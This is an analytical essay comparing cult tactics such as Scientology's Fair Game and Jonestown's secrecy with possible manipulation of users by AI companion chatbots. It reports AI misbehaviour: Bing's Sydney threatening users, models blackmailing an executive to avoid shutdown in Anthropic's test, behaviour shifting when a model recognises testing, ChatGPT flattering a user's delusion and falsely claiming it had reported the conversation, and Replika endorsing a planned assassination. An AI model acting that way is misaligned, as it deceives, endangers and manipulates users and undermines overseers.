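Until recently, most chatbots could not recall earlier conversations. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on all of a user's past conversations, though users can turn this off. With memory, a persona can mention an old confession when it will affect the user most. Even without memory, the company may still have the conversation on its servers, just as Scientology still had a folder after the auditor had forgotten the session.

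Other people may be able to read what a user tells a chatbot, even if the user feels alone with it. Companies give some staff and contractors access to conversations for purposes such as investigating abuse. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers could look at conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could inform the police. That summer, search engines also listed ChatGPT conversations that users had made shareable, often without realising that strangers could find them.

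Courts can demand the records too. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. That obligation ended for new conversations in September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In February 2026 another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that legal privilege did not stop prosecutors from seeing documents a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude. His reasons included that Claude was not a lawyer and that its maker's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. But that same month a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself, because she had produced it for her lawsuit. None of these cases involved secrets told to a companion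 chatbot, but they show that confiding in a chatbot does not carry the same legal protection as confiding in a lawyer.

In 2020, someone who had stolen therapy notes from the Finnish clinic chain Vastaamo demanded money from thousands of its patients. The blackmailer had no relationship with any of them and needed only the notes, their contact details and a way to publish.

### Could a chatbot make the threat itself?

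In February 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a German student that it could reveal his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job. The student, Marvin von Hagen, had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, and it had found him through a web search. It made similar threats to the philosopher Seth Lazar, then deleted them. Neither man had confided in the chatbot, and it had no apparent means of carrying out the threats. People shared the exchanges largely as a curiosity.

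In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick in 12 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

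Critics said the test practically invited blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had placed the secret and the shutdown plan close together and left few other ways to prevent the shutdown. A model might have treated the situation as a story in which it was obviously meant to use the affair. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent where it stated that it was being tested. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as playing along with an obvious test, although the model could also have been playing a role when it said the situation was real.

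Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail in tests of this kind. But it also recognised tests more often than earlier models did, and the model sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition. The low blackmail rate is encouraging, but it may be partly because the model recognised the tests.

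The executive in Anthropic's test had not told the model his secret and was not attached to the model. It could threaten him because it had an email account and he cared what his wife and colleagues thought of him. A companion that exists only in a chat window has no way to tell anyone a user's secret. It could bluff, but to carry out a threat it would need access to the user's email or contacts, or help from someone with that access. The company that runs the companion already has the chat records, and a hacker or a jealous partner could get them.

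Shared guilt is also difficult for a chatbot to create alone. It could encourage a user to do something illegal and help with it, giving the user a reason to hide the conversation. But the chatbot has no reputation to lose in the user's town and cannot go to prison, so the user has no leverage over it. The masters in DOS were bound partly by what they had done to each other. A chatbot would have to involve other people to reproduce that.

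A chatbot can use personal information to persuade a user without human help. In a 2025 study of short online debates, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the other person, such as age and political affiliation. Without those facts, it did about as well as the humans. A much larger study that year, led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that tailoring political arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. Both studies used demographic details and survey answers, so their results may not apply to a companion chatbot whose user has told it why their marriage failed. Yearsley claims that her company got every change in behaviour it wanted from its users, including doubled sales, but she does not separate the effect of users' disclosures from that of everything else the chatbots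 did.

A threat would also damage the trust that led the user to confide. When Armstrong became afraid of the church, he found a lawyer. But if an AI companion brings up a user's old grief while advising them to leave a job, the user may notice only that it remembered the grief.

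## How do followers defend a leader against critics?

A group can sue, discredit or frighten its critics, even though most of them have never told it secrets it could use against them. In Scientology, L. Ron Hubbard made these tactics a written policy called Fair Game.

Scientologists use the term "Suppressive Person" for someone they believe is trying to harm Scientology. In 1965 Hubbard wrote that the church would not punish members for anything they did to a Suppressive Person declared "fair game". Under an October 1967 policy letter, an enemy could be "tricked, sued or lied to or destroyed". In a letter a year later, Hubbard ended the practice of declaring people fair game because it caused "bad public relations", but he left the other rules on how to treat Suppressive Persons in place.

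The Church of Scientology says that its Fair Game policy only denied expelled members the protection of Scientology's internal justice system, and that outsiders misread it. Hubbard swore in 1976 that he had never meant to authorise harassment or illegal acts. But several courts found that the conduct continued after 1968. In 1976 a California appeal court upheld a verdict that the church had maliciously accused a former member, Gene Allard, of theft. The trial judge had given the church most of the trial to prove that it had repealed the policy, but it failed. In 1984 Judge Breckenridge found in the Armstrong case that the church had used Fair Game against outsiders. Mr Justice Latey reached a similar conclusion in a London custody case that year. In 1989 the court in Larry Wollersheim's case found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Scientologists had set out to ruin his business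 after he left.

### Paulette Cooper

Paulette Cooper, a freelance journalist in New York, published *The Scandal of Scientology* in 1971. The church sued her and her publisher, which withdrew the book. By the usual count, Scientology organisations eventually brought 19 lawsuits against her in several countries. She also received threatening phone calls, and her neighbours received anonymous letters with obscene accusations about her.

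In December 1972 a spokesman for the church in New York reported two anonymous bomb threats and named Cooper as a suspect. The FBI found her fingerprint on one of the letters. She told a grand jury that she had never seen it, and in May 1973 the grand jury indicted her for sending the threats and for perjury. She faced up to 15 years in prison. A visitor had once asked Cooper to sign a petition and had kept her gloves on. Cooper later believed that this visitor had taken a sheet of paper Cooper had touched.

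While she waited for trial, a Scientologist calling himself Jerry Levin befriended her and reported on her to the Guardian's Office. When she talked of suicide, he wrote that it would be great for Scientology. Her weight fell to about 83 pounds, and she spent about $19,000 on lawyers. She then answered questions under sodium pentothal, a so-called truth drug, and the doctor believed her. Prosecutors postponed the trial and dropped the charges in 1975, but that did not show who had sent the letters.

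In the spring of 1976 the Guardian's Office drew up Operation Freakout, a plan to get Cooper "incarcerated in a mental institution or jail". One Scientologist was to imitate her voice and threaten an Arab consulate by phone. Another would post a written threat, and a third would dress like her and talk in a launderette about killing the president. The office later added a plan to trick her into touching a blank sheet of paper and then type a threat to Henry Kissinger on it. It never carried out the full operation.

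Cooper gave up that December. She settled several of the suits, agreed not to republish the book and signed a statement that parts of it were misleading. Seven months later the FBI raided the church and found the plans, along with papers showing that the office had framed her in 1972. She sued, and the church settled with her in 1985. No court convicted anyone of forging the bomb threats. If the office had kept fewer records, many people would probably still believe she sent them.

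The Guardian's Office treated other critics in similar ways. Malicious Life, a podcast on the history of hacking and espionage, describes a training exercise on how to get rid of a hostile official. Suggested answers included ordering hundreds of dollars' worth of liquor in his name and sending his employer evidence that he took bribes. In March 1976 Sharon Thomas, the agent in the Justice Department, drove the mayor of Clearwater, Gabriel Cazares, around Washington and pretended to run over Michael Meisner. The office hoped to end the mayor's career by claiming that he had fled the scene.

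### Thousands of lawsuits

The Church of Scientology fought the IRS far more through lawsuits than through covert operations. The IRS withdrew the tax exemption of the church's main California corporation in 1967, and the US Tax Court upheld that decision in 1984. In 1991 *Time* magazine counted 71 active Scientology suits against the IRS. The journalist Lawrence Wright put the total at about 200 suits by the church and more than 2,300 by individual members. According to a 1997 investigation by *The New York Times*, private detectives working for the church's lawyers also looked into the lives of tax officials, and one searched for housing violations in buildings that three officials owned.

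In October 1993 the Church of Scientology paid $12.5 million and dropped its lawsuits against the IRS, and the IRS exempted about 150 Scientology organisations from tax. The IRS said it decided on the merits after a two-year examination of the church's finances. The lawsuits must have made a settlement attractive to the IRS, but nobody has shown that it would have refused the exemption without them.

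In the early 1990s Scientologists brought about 50 suits against the Cult Awareness Network, an American charity that advised worried families and spoke to the press about high-demand groups. Many of the plaintiffs had applied to join the network and sued when it turned them down. The case that ruined it was brought by Jason Scott, an 18-year-old Pentecostal, over a failed "deprogramming" in which men hired by his mother had held him for five days. A volunteer for the network had referred her to the deprogrammer, Rick Ross, who later founded the Cult Education Institute. Scott had never been a Scientologist, but his lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, was one. In 1995 a jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million, of which the network had to pay about $1.1 million. It went bankrupt, and in 1996 another Scientologist lawyer bought its name and telephone number for $20,000, so families who called for advice about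 Scientology could reach a Scientologist instead.

### Scientology's defence

The church has always described all this as self-defence. Any taxpayer may sue the IRS, and governments did treat the church harshly. American officials seized its E-Meters in 1963, the Australian state of Victoria banned the practice of Scientology in 1965, and Britain kept foreign Scientologists out from 1968 to 1980. Scientologists regarded the Cult Awareness Network as a hate group that encouraged kidnapping, and the jury in Scott's case did find that his deprogrammers had broken the law.

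Persecution could explain why the church sued so often, but it can't excuse framing a journalist for a crime. The church blames the framing on the Guardian's Office, which it later disbanded. The office can't have been responsible for the suits against the network, which came a decade later, but those suits were lawful. Critics doubt that the church always sued to win. They quote Hubbard's 1955 advice that "the purpose of the suit is to harass and discourage rather than to win", though he was writing about people who used Scientology's materials without permission.

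### Synanon's tape

Charles Dederich founded Synanon in California in 1958 as a programme for drug addicts. By the 1970s it was a high-demand group that called itself a church, and he spoke to its members over an internal radio system. In a talk recorded in 1977, he said he was "quite willing to break some lawyer's legs".

Paul Morantz, a Los Angeles lawyer, won a $300,000 judgment against Synanon in September 1978. Three weeks later a rattlesnake bit him when he reached into his letterbox. Someone had cut off its rattle. He spent six days in hospital. Neighbours had noted the number plate of a suspicious car, which led police to two Synanon members, Lance Kenton and Joseph Musico. Police found the recordings when they searched Synanon's property.

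In 1980 all three men pleaded no contest to conspiracy to murder, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. Kenton and Musico went to jail for a year. Dederich, who was ill, got probation on condition that he stop running Synanon. Because there was no trial, no court had to decide whether he had ordered the attack on Morantz or whether Kenton and Musico had taken his general talk about lawyers as permission. Dederich's recorded words did not settle that question, and the prosecutors at Rajneeshpuram had no such recording of Rajneesh.

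### Why a lone critic usually gives up

A large group can exhaust a critic in court even if it loses the case, because it can spread its legal costs over thousands of members while the critic pays for every hour of a lawyer's time. In 1991 *Time* estimated that Scientology spent $20 million a year on more than 100 lawyers. Lawrence Wollersheim, a former member, sued the church in 1980 and won in 1986. Scientologists outside the courthouse chanted that he would get "not one thin dime", and the church did not pay him until 2002, when the reduced award had grown with interest to about $8.7 million.

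Members also gave their time. In 1985 about 1,500 Scientologists filled a Los Angeles courthouse and asked for photocopies of documents in Wollersheim's file, to keep reporters from getting them. That year thousands more went to Portland to protest against a $39 million verdict for another former member. Most of them were acting legally. The Portland judge later declared a mistrial, citing the closing arguments of the former member's lawyer.

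These methods worked less well against opponents with money. The church sued *Time* for $416 million over its 1991 article, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 1996.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o had no such resources when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Within hours, thousands were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* concluded that AI companies should normally give several months' notice before withdrawing a model.

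In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In one petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, paying users objected to "hidden switches" and asked the company to keep its promise.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would last. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports a petition with more than 20,000 signatures and letters from users in China to the OpenAI investors Microsoft and SoftBank. Other users tried to build their own replacements. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT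 users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a psychologist who thinks "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go.

OpenAI went ahead with the GPT-4o shutdown on 13 February. It said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. That figure understates the model's popularity, because people on free accounts had been unable to choose it since August. Some campaigners have not given up. In *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, published in October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported a new proposal that OpenAI archive its retired models by releasing their weights, the numbers that would let other people run them. OpenAI was then about to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from its API, the service through which developers use its models.

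### What the posts show

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. Nearly 60 per cent fitted none of the study's ten categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few active people could have shaped the results.

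Lai also examined why grief and inconvenience turned into a protest about rights. Using word lists, she found rights language in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15 per cent of those that did not. It appeared in 52 per cent of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced". Language about friendship and betrayal showed no such pattern. This suggests people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to what they had lost. But someone who complains about being forced is already close to talking about rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same complaint.

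*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts, and checks on its reliability are unfinished. About 40 per cent of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37 per cent cited trust or the relationship, 31 per cent the way it wrote and responded, and 29 per cent users' rights. Among the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42 per cent called for it to restore or keep the model, and 1 per cent asked for compensation or similar redress.

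Both studies sampled people who cared enough to use the hashtag, so they describe the campaign well but provide little evidence about other GPT-4o users.

### Did OpenAI staff receive threats?

There is only weak evidence for a more serious claim, that users sent OpenAI employees death threats written by the model. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a summary of a podcast segment, says that employees were receiving threatening messages, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. It attributes this to Rune Kvist, who works for a different company, AIUC. It does not quote any messages, name any recipients, or mention death threats or a police report.

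The timing makes some hostility plausible. The summary appeared on 10 November 2025, four days after an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. In *AI Craziness*, Mowshowitz (2025) covers the reaction to that post and mentions no threats. He quotes roon describing an "outpouring of messages" from very depressed people who said that talking to GPT-4o kept them from something worse. An employee could receive both threats and pleas, but only the pleas are supported by a first-hand account.

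Mowshowitz also says that some campaigners repeatedly posted GPT-4o's output word for word. He considers them "mind controlled", though he thinks most campaigners are not. One user he quotes called such labels dehumanising and an excuse to dismiss people who were resisting a paternalistic company. AI-written text is poor evidence of control, because someone may simply ask a chatbot to write or translate an angry letter, and many people had reason to do so in a campaign with 38 languages. To show that a threat originated with GPT-4o, an investigator would need to read the conversation that produced it and see whether the user or the chatbot first suggested sending it.

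### Were they behaving like customers?

People have mourned products before. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it received more than 400,000 calls and letters, and it brought the old drink back after 79 days. A psychiatrist who listened to some of the calls told executives that people sounded as if they were discussing a death in the family. Grief and a successful protest therefore don't show that GPT-4o had unusual influence over its users. Customers also commonly use most of the campaign's known tactics, including petitions, cancelled subscriptions and letters to investors.

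The attachment itself seems less ordinary. One user in Lai's study said of a persona named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", whereas Coca-Cola drinkers did not think they were losing an individual. Some campaigners also argued for the AI's interests. Wu's rights and welfare category appears in 12 per cent of posts with a demand, but it covers both human and AI rights, so the number of campaigners who saw themselves as defending GPT-4o for its own sake is unknown.

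The users who campaigned for GPT-4o were defending something they valued, as were the Scientologists who marched in Portland. Their campaign differs from Fair Game in what people did. No reliable report describes them forging evidence, planting a false friend or suing a critic into bankruptcy. They also had a much stronger opponent, since OpenAI could wait until they lost interest. A single employee or a bereaved family suing the company would be easier to wear down. A crowd can do that without a Guardian's Office if enough people each send one cruel message, and a chatbot lets each person write many more.

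### Did the model organise them?

Neither Lai nor Wu found that GPT-4o organised the campaign, but neither was looking for this. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in her sample, and Wu did not record whether AI had written a post.

The timing of the posts is evidence against GPT-4o having centrally directed them. Posting peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, around the times when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT and most users could no longer talk to it. However, the model could have encouraged people beforehand, and some could still reach it through the API. Many people made the same demand, but this doesn't show whether the model directed them. It could happen because a system pushed its users towards one goal, or because a company took the same product away from all of them on the same day.

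GPT-4o may have contributed to the protest against its retirement without organising it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The paper suggests understanding the protest as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That division is too sharp, since some of the people in Lai's study had built their work around GPT-4o. The warning is still reasonable, because a model that makes people fond of it gains defenders even if it never asks for them.

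Companies can mobilise their users. In March 2024 TikTok showed its American users a notice urging them to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app, and the calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. The committee considering the bill approved it by 50 votes to 0 the same day. Everyone could see who had organised the calls, because the notice was on millions of screens. A company that had its chatbot make the same request in private conversations, worded differently for each user, would be much harder to catch. This tactic has no obvious connection with the GPT-4o campaign, in which users were fighting the company.

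## What makes insiders talk, and who would expose an AI?

A campaign hidden from outsiders may still fail if an insider talks. Michael Meisner's evidence helped convict the leaders of the Guardian's Office, but he first spent a year helping them deceive the FBI.

### Meisner and his guards

When the office learned in August 1976 of a warrant for Meisner's arrest, it moved him from motel to motel in and around Los Angeles under false names. His superiors told him to shave his head and dress like an ageing man trying to look hip. According to the *Stipulation of Evidence*, he spent his days in libraries reading about the security of government buildings, to support a cover story that he had broken into them for an exposé. Duke Snider visited him on 28 October and reported a week later that Meisner "is not a traitor and will cooperate".

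Snider was probably right at the time. Meisner complained that the cover-up was too slow and that nobody told him what was happening. In April 1977 Henning Heldt, who ran the American office, promised that Gerald Wolfe would plead guilty within six weeks and that Meisner could then surrender. Later that month Meisner threatened to go back to Washington and handle the case himself, and Heldt put him under guard. On 1 May he refused to move to another apartment. Two guards handcuffed and gagged him, dragged him to a car and forced him onto the floor, where one held him down with his feet.

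Even this did not make Meisner inform on the church. Wolfe pleaded guilty in May, but an official told Meisner that he could not surrender until the IRS granted the church its tax exemption. On 29 May he escaped the one guard with him by taxi and took a bus to Las Vegas. He was still a committed Scientologist and wanted time to think. He phoned the office the next day and returned after Heldt promised to meet him.

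By mid-June he had decided to go to the authorities. He pretended to cooperate until the guards stopped staying overnight, and at six in the morning on 20 June he left with a few clothes. He took two buses to a bowling alley and called the prosecutor on the case collect, giving the operator Wolfe's name in case Scientology had an agent in the prosecutor's office. FBI agents arrived about two hours later.

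Three weeks earlier, an official had asked a colleague to brief the thirteen people who had been in contact with Meisner and knew that Scientology was hiding him. None of the thirteen exposed the cover-up before Meisner did.

### Rajneeshpuram after Sheela left

At Rajneeshpuram, the leader did more than any defector to open the place to investigators. When Sheela left for Europe in September 1985, a dozen top aides fled with her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Aide to Indian Guru Pleads Guilty to Charges*. After Rajneesh publicly accused them and invited the authorities in, FBI agents and state police pulled microphones out of the walls and found two secret laboratories, according to The Oregonian.

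David Knapp, the mayor, known to followers as Swami Krishna Deva, left in the exodus that followed. On 28 October he secretly agreed to testify against Sheela and the others. West German police arrested her the same day, and Rajneesh was already in custody. Knapp had little left to protect except himself. He entered the federal witness protection programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here* notes that a later book's reconstruction of the poisoning relied heavily on what he and Ava Avalos had told the authorities in 1985.

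Legal pressure gets people to talk, but it also gives a jury reasons to doubt them. Canby records that the deals behind the testimony against Sally-Anne Croft and Susan Hagan required the witnesses to tell the truth, but several let the government alone decide whether a witness had complied. The Independent reported that Knapp admitted under cross-examination that he had previously lied under oath many times.

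The plot to murder Charles Turner took much longer to reach court. A grand jury indicted the plotters in 1990, about five years after they met to plan it. The Oregonian credits Sheela's former bodyguard, Alma Peralta, who contacted federal authorities from West Germany and received a light sentence for her information. Canby credits Avalos. According to the Department of Justice, Jane Stork, who had helped buy the guns, did not plead guilty to the conspiracy until 2005.

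### Deborah Layton's warning

Deborah Layton had belonged to Peoples Temple since 1971 and helped manage its money. In December 1977 she moved to Jonestown, its settlement in Guyana. She found armed guards, long days of field work and meals mostly of rice instead of the refuge Jim Jones had promised. On what he called "white nights", Jones summoned everyone and told them that enemies were about to attack. On one of these nights the residents, including children, lined up to drink a red liquid they had been told was poison. Jones then said it had been a test of loyalty.

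Layton got away because the Temple sent her to work in Georgetown, the capital. There she could contact her sister, who sent her a plane ticket. Jones had told his followers that he had a spy in the United States embassy, but Layton went there in May 1978, gave a signed statement about the suicide plan and flew home with the consul's help.

In June Layton described the rehearsals in a sworn affidavit, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported it. Officials did little. The consul had visited Jonestown, where residents told him they were content, and he found the idea of mass suicide hard to believe. That month the embassy cabled Washington to suggest asking Guyana to assert its authority over the settlement. The cable did not mention Layton's warning, and the State Department rejected the idea. Leo Ryan, a California congressman, took her seriously and spoke to her before he flew to Guyana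 in November. Temple gunmen killed him and four others on 18 November, and the mass deaths followed within hours.

Nearly everyone at Jonestown knew about the rehearsals, but almost none could safely tell an outsider. Layton was unusual in having a posting in the capital and a sister who could pay for a ticket.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

A common argument against large secret plots is that somebody would have talked. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any one year, whatever the others do. A plot of one person has a 1 per cent chance of exposure that year. With a hundred insiders, the chance that all stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one talks is about 63 per cent.

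Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed scandals to try to estimate the real rate of leaks: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He calculated a minimum chance of a leak per person per year from the number of staff and the time to exposure. The lowest result was about 4 in a million, and the FBI result was about 60 times higher. Even at the lowest rate, a plot that needs constant upkeep can involve only about 2,500 people to keep its chance of exposure over five years below 5 per cent.

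The model has mathematical problems. Grimes calculates the probability that at least one person talks in a year, then uses it as if it were the average number of leaks. For the plot of a hundred people, his formula gives 47 per cent instead of 63. The difference is negligible when leaks are very unlikely, as they are in most small plots at his estimated rates. In the original paper, the probability that a plot had been exposed also fell as conspirators died, although a plot cannot become unexposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this and said that his conclusions stood. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agrees that bigger and older plots are more likely to be exposed, but cites another critic's view that a basic error at the start makes the whole model inaccurate.

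The estimates are a more serious weakness. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only plots that had been exposed, and nobody knows how many never were. Grimes also counted whole institutions, including 30,000 people at the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. He chose to do this because a larger headcount gives a lower leak rate, which favours the conspirators. But it makes his rates a poor guide to how often people who actually share a secret reveal it. If 50 people at Rajneeshpuram had known about the poisonings, even Grimes's highest rate would give only about a 1 per cent chance of exposure a year, whereas the secret actually lasted about a year.

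Insiders also differ in how likely they are to talk, and that likelihood can change over time. In November 1976 Meisner had almost no intention of talking, but seven months later, after a broken promise and weeks as a prisoner, he was planning his escape. Departures also affect one another. Once Sheela had left and Rajneesh had accused her, each remaining member of her circle had to consider who else might make a deal first. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still treats leaks as independent and equally likely at any moment, so it misses both effects.

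Hagen also questions whether a leak is enough to expose a plot, since people have to believe it. He cites apparent confessions to political assassinations that never changed the official account. Layton's affidavit is a stronger example, because her warning was accurate and the deaths still came five months later.

### A hundred users with one conversation each

Suppose an AI system were steering a hundred users towards the same goal, and each had a 1 per cent chance of telling someone within a year. The chance that at least one of them would talk is again 63 per cent. Meisner could name his superiors, describe the burglaries and tell the FBI who else had taken part, but a user could show only one conversation, which might look like an ordinary case of a chatbot agreeing with a troubled person.

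Somebody would need at least two similar reports to notice a pattern. On the same assumptions, the chance that two or more of the hundred users talk is about 26 per cent, and for three or more it is about 8 per cent. Their reports would also have to reach the same person, who would have to see the resemblance.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the true one could be far higher. Wolfe had reason to keep quiet because he knew he was a burglar, but a user who thinks they have met a conscious machine may post about it soon afterwards. Adele Lopez found so many Spiral Personas because users posted about them. Steering a million people would probably produce thousands of reports, so an AI system that needed secrecy would do better to steer only a few people. A persona could also ask its user to keep their conversations private, but the request might make the user suspicious.

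### What recovered users and families have shown

The best-documented report from a user came from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. It urged him to warn the authorities, and he wrote to government agencies and security experts. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He finally described the theory to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false.

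Brooks gave his transcript to *The New York Times*, which published an analysis of it that August. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied it. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour, it claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler ran automated checks on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages and found that more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. In November Brooks sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed him.

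While they delayed, Brooks and Meisner each kept taking their doubts to the party responsible for the problem, which kept reassuring them. Unlike Meisner, Brooks was not under guard, but he did need someone else to ask.

He also helped to build the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson founded in Quebec in 2025 after a relative needed hospital treatment following conversations with ChatGPT. By 2026 it had collected hundreds of accounts from users and their families. By comparing them, the group can show that the same thing was happening to strangers, which no single member could have shown alone. It hears mostly from people who have realised they were harmed, so a user who is still happy to go along with a persona is unlikely to contact it.

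Families sometimes find conversations that a user never reported. After 16-year-old Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, his parents looked through his phone and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, although nobody had contacted them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Relatives can find such conversations only if they can unlock the device and the user has not deleted them.

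### What the companies can see

The company that runs a chatbot is best placed to find a pattern across users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures measure how common these signs were, but not whether the chatbot was pushing people towards a shared goal.

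Companies can also connect accounts that look harmless separately. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that groups similar conversations without a person reading them. It uncovered a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation necessarily broke the company's rules. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Both companies were looking for people who misuse a chatbot. They would have to search a chatbot's replies for a common purpose to detect whether it was exploiting its users. They would also need a reliable way to review those replies, because a misaligned model assigned to check its own conversations might hide what it found, though this is speculation.

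A company may also prefer not to look for evidence of harm, because that evidence can help someone suing it and the behaviour that causes the harm may be popular. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that it had gone ahead with the update because trial users liked it, even though some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. That October, according to *The New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

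Even a company willing to search its users' conversations may not be allowed or able to. European data-protection law gives special protection to information about health, religion and sex, which people often discuss with AI companions. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider keeps no conversations. If a user runs an open model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation.

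If the company itself were steering users, its employees would be the insiders, and the calculations for human plots would apply again. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. In September California passed a law that protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Someone who reported that an AI companion was manipulating lonely users would probably need to rely on other laws.

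### What outside researchers can test

Researchers outside the companies can question a model directly. In August 2025 the developer Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, in which one language model plays a suggestible user for 20 exchanges and another grades the chatbot's replies. The models he tested differed greatly in how readily they encouraged delusions. Such a test can reveal a general tendency, but it would miss a persona that behaved differently with one user after six months.

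Researchers who study real conversations mostly depend on what people choose to give them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 users, many of them from a support group. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in about a fifth of their messages. The study could compare users with one another, which Brooks and the Raines could not do. But to tell whether a chatbot was steering certain people, researchers would also need its conversations with similar users it had not tried to steer, and only the companies have many of those.

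## Have chatbots moved users toward violence or crime?

Some chatbot users have attacked people or come close to it. Jaswant Singh Chail's case has the fullest public record. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, he got into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. The judge heard from psychiatrists over six days, then set out the evidence in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

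### What Chail's companion told him

Chail had been preparing for most of 2021. Early that year he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He looked for a gun on the dark web, then bought the crossbow on 9 November. He already had it when he joined the companion app Replika on 2 December and created a persona called Sarai.

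He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, according to RNZ (2023). When he said he was an assassin, it told him it still loved him. It said it did not think he was mad. In an exchange that prosecutors made public, he told it his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it called this wise. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

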